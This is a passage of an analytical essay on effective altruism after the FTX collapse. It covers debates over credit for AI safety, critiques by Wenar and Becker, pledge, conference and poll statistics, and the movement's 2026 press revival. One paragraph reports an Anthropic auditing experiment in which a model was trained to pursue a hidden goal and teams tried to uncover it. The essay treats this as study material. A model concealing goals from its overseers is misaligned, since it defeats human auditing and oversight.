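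This is a fair case for listening to the early worriers, but it has weaknesses. Matthews works for the field's largest funder. He also chose his examples after learning how their careers turned out, and a crowded conference was bound to include a few future successes. He acknowledges that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, reasoned about the future in a similar way and did badly. Wildeford is an awkward example because in 2013, then known as Peter Hurford, he was one of the movement's sceptics about existential risk.

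The most important objection is that the movement could be right about AI's progress without having made AI any safer. In 2026, one forum user argued that the movement didn't deserve credit for noticing the danger, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before effective altruism existed. Critics in 2022 had instead used science fiction to dismiss the danger. The forum user also thought companies would have done much of the research anyway, because customers want reliable products.

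Members answered by listing what the movement had helped build, including government safety institutes, training programmes and organisations that test AI models. These are only means to safer AI, which is what the objector was asking for. One defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

An experiment that members brought up shows how hard it is to award credit. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One of the successful teams was barred from using the main interpretability tool and searched the training data instead. The experiment therefore shows that auditors need good access to a model, but it is weaker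 evidence for the value of the interpretability tools that the movement's donors had paid for.

The movement's early work may also have done harm. Some members worry that it helped start the race between AI companies sooner by introducing the founders of DeepMind to each other and encouraging the founding of OpenAI. Matthews raised a similar doubt in 2022 about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The donation records support the claim that the movement made the AI safety field much larger, but nobody has shown how much safer that field has made AI, or whether the benefit outweighs any harm from a faster race.

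### The obituaries

Leif Wenar's "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" appeared in Wired on 27 March 2024, the day before Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called it one of two "mighty takedowns" from around that time. The other was by the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, who called the movement's thinkers philistines.

Longterm Wiki summarises the two main arguments of Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, and a reply by Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol. First, Wenar wrote that GiveWell and similar groups do not tell donors about the harm caused by the charities they recommend. For example, people use bed nets for fishing, and some deaths have been linked to cash transfers. Pettigrew agreed that evaluators should be more open about such harms and count them in their estimates. Donors ought to know about these harms even when they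 don't change the recommendation, as with a programme that saved 100 lives and caused two deaths, which would still save 98 lives on balance.

Wenar's second argument was that donors have power over poor people and don't have to answer to them. Better calculations can't solve this problem, because a village that dislikes a foreign charity's work has no way to dismiss its donors. The objection applies to most foreign aid, not only effective altruism. Luke Kemp made a similar point about AI safety, where a few funders choose which ideas to support.

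Effective altruists were divided about Wenar's essay. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* replied that someone could accept every claim in it and conclude only that some charities have various faults. A commenter under Arden (2024), in *[Linkpost] Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* thought Wenar was right that GiveWell sometimes relied on flimsy evidence, such as a single phone call to a charity's employee. A post with the same title on the effective altruism forum said that none of the incidents were news but that having them in one place was useful.

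These arguments are about whether effective altruism deserved to survive. They don't predict whether it would, so they aren't enough to justify the word "deaths" in Wenar's title.

Quillette's essay is closer to a forecast. It called 2023 "one long PR disaster" for the movement and warned that a loss of credibility could severely damage its projects. It also quoted the writer Erik Hoel, who had said after FTX's collapse that if barely anyone used the term "effective altruism" in ten years, Bankman-Fried would be the reason. Hoel's prediction was conditional on the term fading, but four years later a government department was using it in a slogan.

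Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that if fear about safety had motivated Altman's dismissal, it had backfired badly by making effective altruist thinking less relevant to the technology industry. Later evidence points mainly to a loss of trust, so fear about safety probably wasn't the motive. The expected decline didn't happen either, since a company with effective altruists among its first investors and staff is now worth more than a trillion dollars. The investor Balaji Srinivasan said every AI company would have to choose between effective altruism and "effective accelerationism", which favours building AI as fast as possible. Anthropic did very well even though it rejected the first label and never adopted the second.

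Quillette correctly predicted that Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk would rise considerably, and the funder's yearly commitments have grown about twentyfold since 2023. The essay also warned that this would take money from the poor. But by MacAskill's figures, donors have given more than $2 billion to highly effective global health charities since 2015, and total giving to effective charities of all kinds rose by about 40% in the latest year. The 40% figure is a provisional estimate, and neither figure shows what the poor would have received if the movement had ignored AI.

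Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks ideas that he thinks have too much power. Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, treats superintelligent AI, settlement of the galaxy and the defeat of death as parts of one fantasy of salvation through technology. He argues that the fantasy depends on growth that can't physically continue, and that it gives billionaires an excuse to neglect present problems. His case against Mars colonies and endless growth is strong, but it has little bearing on AI over the next ten years, because a machine could be very dangerous without leaving Earth.

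### What fell and what recovered

The movement did shrink after FTX, though by less than the obituaries suggested.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have signed the 10% pledge | Over 7,000 (August 2022) | 10,000 (August 2025) | Kept growing |
| New pledges a year | About 870 (2024) | 1,080 (2025) | Recovering, but below the record of about 1,500 |
| People attending EA Global conferences | 2,294 (2024) | 2,943 (2025) | Recovered, with a record for a single event |
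| Forum users who log in | 11,318 (2024) | 11,419 (2025) | Flat |
| American adults who really know the term | About 1–3% (2022–23) | 1–2% (2025) | No clear change |
| AI safety grants from the main funders | About $80 million (2023) | About $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | Far above the level before FTX |

The total number of pledges is the least informative figure in the table, because it rises every year unless more people cancel than join. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) celebrates the 10,000th pledge, but a commenter under *A big milestone* (2025) pointed out that only about 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year. Some of the rest may give without recording it.

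New pledges are a better guide. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* reports that new pledges to Giving What We Can grew 24% in 2025, which implies about 870 in 2024. Klijnstra (2026) explained that the charity's 2026 target of about 1,500 would roughly match its best year. By this measure, the movement recruited donors in 2025 at a little over 70% of its record rate.

Conferences recovered faster. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that 1,596 people attended the London event in 2025, 12% more than the year before and the most at any EA Global conference.

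Angelina Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reported that the number of people using the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. That figure includes a lot of light contact, since viewing three pages of the movement's website counts as engagement. Some of the percentages are also wrong. Attendance at regional conferences rose from 2,866 to 3,238, an increase of 13%, but the post gives 20%. The number of highly engaged members in one set of university groups rose from 36 to 84, which is an increase of 133%, not the 233% reported.

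FTX can't explain the whole decline. In 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism stopped trying to grow the movement so that it could work on its own foundations, and it called its plan for 2025 and 2026 the first concerted effort at growth since FTX. It also said the movement's brand needed improvement. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* later reported that its programmes had grown without extra spending.

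### What the public thought

Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism for the collapse of FTX to damage. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* describes polls taken before and after the collapse, between May 2022 and October 2023, which found no dramatic change in awareness. In the last poll, about 16% of adults claimed to have heard of the movement, but only 1–3% could show that they had.

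Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 adults in early 2025 and got similar results. About 12% claimed to know the term "effective altruism", but 8% also claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. About as many people claimed to know of MacAskill as of an invented person.

Among those who really knew the movement, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change from the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*. But a real change would have been hard to detect, because 1% of 5,600 respondents is only 56 people, which gives the 65% figure a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

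Among people who passed the stricter test of knowing about effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. The scandal probably caused some of this difference, but people who follow financial news may differ in other ways too. The test also counted a mention of the scandal as knowledge of effective altruism, so it included people who knew the movement only from the scandal.

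All these surveys predate the government's attacks of September 2026. Approval had already slipped slightly among people who heard a short description of the movement for the first time, and Republicans were among the groups where it fell most.

### The return of 2026

In autumn 2026 the press announced that effective altruism was back. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement had faded after FTX and then returned to the news through a feud with the Trump White House. The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea". After Anthropic went public, Shultz called the movement "ascendant" and Stock wrote of its "big payday".

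Conferences and pledges had been growing since 2025, so the movement's return was sudden only in the coverage. Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, describes a New York conference in October 2025 where attendees got T-shirts with the message that the world is awful, better than it was, and capable of becoming much better. His essay came out in September 2026, around the time of the Department of War's slogan. Reporters had based their coverage on scandals in 2022 and 2023, and they now based it on a political fight and a stock market record, which are poor measures of a movement's size.

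Supporters exaggerated too. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, contrasted Trump's poor ratings with the majority support for effective altruism among people familiar with it. But nearly every American has an opinion of the president, while hardly any know the movement, and those who do are more likely than most to have sought it out.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a growing share of the movement's money goes to other effective altruists. It cites the fundraising platform Manifund, which had hired Caroline Ellison after her fraud conviction. Coefficient Giving's recruitment team did give away more than $150 million in 2025, about 15% of what the funder gave to all causes. AI safety grants pay many more people with ties to the movement, but nobody has published a count of them, so the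 claimed increase remains unproven.

The claim that the name declined while the network grew is partly right. The public hardly knew the name before or after FTX. It lost value mainly among people who work in AI and policy, some of whom dropped or avoided it. One member said in 2026 that the name was toxic in many places, so it was sometimes best if nobody credited the movement with its successes. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that many members were staying silent during the government's attacks and that many, even in AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

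Money and conference attendance grew in the same period, which supports the second half of the claim. But the size of the network depends on who is counted as a member. MacAskill now counts anyone who acts on the movement's way of thinking, whatever they call themselves, so a person who publicly leaves the movement can still add to its growth.

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, published in Fortune on 5 December 2026, Scharpf (2026), an economist who works in international development, told effective altruists that they had not invented cost-effective philanthropy. She is right, since Ord learned from Matheny about health measures that already existed. Her headline is less convincing about Anthropic, the largest AI company with roots in the movement, because a company can only launder its reputation with a name it is willing to use, and Anthropic's president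 had called the name "effective altruism" outdated.
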